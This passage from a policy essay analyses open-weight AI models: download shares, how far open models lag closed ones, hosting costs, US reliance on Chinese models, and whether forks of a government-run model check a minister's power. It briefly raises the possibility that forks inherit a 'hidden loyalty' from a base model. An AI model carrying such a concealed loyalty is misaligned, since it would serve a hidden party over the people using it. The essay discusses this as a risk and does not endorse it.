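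Some later developments fit their argument poorly. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Over roughly the same period, models uploaded by companies fell from 69% to 37% of downloads, while those uploaded by individual users rose from 17% to 39%.

However, uploading a model is much easier than training one from scratch, and many of those users adapt a company's model. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads of models that organisations had trained themselves. In May 2025, one of Meta's Llama models had 6 million downloads. The Pythia models from EleutherAI, a non-profit, had 900,000, and a model from OLMo, another non-profit project, had 29,000. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration had begun to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14%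 of recent downloads.

Whether an open model can replace a closed one also depends on how good it is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
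| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag has stayed between about two and six months, with no steady trend. It grows between releases. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, and put the lag at about 4.4 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6–7 months.

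All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep private, so the owners' real lead is probably longer. A delay of a few months hardly matters for deciding benefits claims, but it matters much more in a contest. For example, a minister whose private model could find security flaws half a year before anyone else's might read the opposition's email throughout that time.

### The cost of running a model

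A citizen who downloads a model's weights for free still needs a computer that can run them. Kimi K2, a popular open model from 2025, has a trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Most people therefore download much smaller models. Lambert and Brand found that about three quarters of the downloads they tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

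Small models have improved a lot, but they are still less capable than the best models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the overall leader on a general index of ability, and the best that could run on one server scored 10 points below. A minister with a data centre would therefore have a better model than the fork Ines's neighbours could run at home.

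Businesses have trouble too. In a Mozilla survey of about 1,400 developers, the most common problem was the cost of computing, named by 27%. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to end up in a finished product. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, blames the tools for running open models rather than the models' abilities.

People who cannot run a large model themselves can rent one from a hosting company. Tan and colleagues warn that this makes users depend on a small number of hosts, which is one reason they want public bodies to run models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August 2026 a single host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

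Relying on a host is still better than relying on the owner of a closed model, because a customer who has a dispute with a host such as Fireworks can take the same weights to another host instead of having to change models. Open release therefore spreads some power, but mostly to organisations with the money and engineers to switch hosts.

### Depending on the next release

Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because its users and selection of models are limited. But Lambert and Brand's figures on downloads and new adaptations also suggest that China is a major supplier of open models.

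In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into this dependence. They describe how a company can download a Chinese model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees argue that altered copies are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment and can take months to replace. They compare what might happen to the case of Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it, along with equipment from another Chinese company, ZTE.

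The committees' investigation looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees chose them as illustrations, so they cannot show how common the practice is. The chairmen are also campaigning for tougher action against Chinese technology, and their report seems to be part of that campaign.

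The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks in one respect, because Alibaba cannot retrain or switch off the copy that Airbnb already has. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs its models on infrastructure in the United States, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. However, Airbnb has no control over Alibaba's next release. The committees point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Chinese developers rely on state support to offer their low prices.

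The committees also found that the United States had no competitive open model at the price companies wanted. Amazon published Ergo's weights 11 days later, which gives companies an American alternative, but it is about three months behind the best Chinese model.

Widder, Whittaker and West therefore seem to have been right that companies and citizens would keep depending on whoever could afford to train and run large models. But open release has changed which companies they depend on, and it has given users a copy that nobody can take back.

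Dependence on a few developers also limits how much variety forks can add. About seven in ten new adaptations start from Qwen, so most new adaptations could share any hidden loyalty in Qwen's models.

### Why little-used forks protect less

The same use of forks can affect authority and concentrated power quite differently, depending on who uses them.

| Who uses the forks | Effect on the official version's authority | Effect on concentrated power |
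|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | None | None, unless the threat of a fork restrains the ruler |
| Citizens, for private advice and for checking rulings | Small | Some protection |
| Councils, for deciding claims | Claimants get conflicting rulings | Power moves from the minister to the councils |

Wider use of forks would take more power from the minister, but it would also put the official version's authority at greater risk. Anyone who dismisses that risk because forks have few users therefore has to accept that forks also do little to disperse power. Public download figures don't separate private use from official use, because a council that decides claims with a fork downloads the model the same way a curious student does.

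A fork that nobody uses may still restrain a ruler who believes people would turn to it. Fogel thinks this happens all the time in software projects, but in *Forks* he advises people not to threaten a fork just to win an argument, because everyone knows that a fork without developers will not last. He adds that developers who share an employer are unlikely to join a fork the employer opposes, even if they privately support it.

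Both problems would be worse for a fork of a ruling model. The fork would need expensive computing power and a steady supply of improvements, and many of the people who could provide them would work for the government or its suppliers. A saved copy would remain usable, but each year it would fall further behind the official version.

Llama's decline suggests that people who dislike a model's direction may not bother to fork it. In January 2025, Meta's models had 37% of the traffic to the leading open models on OpenRouter. By August, none of them was in the monthly top ten. Lambert and Brand attribute the change to a series of Chinese developers whose models replaced Llama. Developers could have kept improving Llama themselves, but it was easier to switch to a rival that another company had paid to train. If Meta felt any pressure to improve, it probably came more from those rivals than from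 the possibility of a fork.

Citizens cannot switch to a rival benefits office, so they would need another way to make the threat of replacing a corrupted version credible. An appeal court could have its own computers and engineers, a budget that a minister could not cut, and the legal power to restore the last ratified version. The minister would then have much less to gain from corrupting the current one. If the arrangement worked, the court would never have to use its copy, so download figures would not capture the arrangement's effect.
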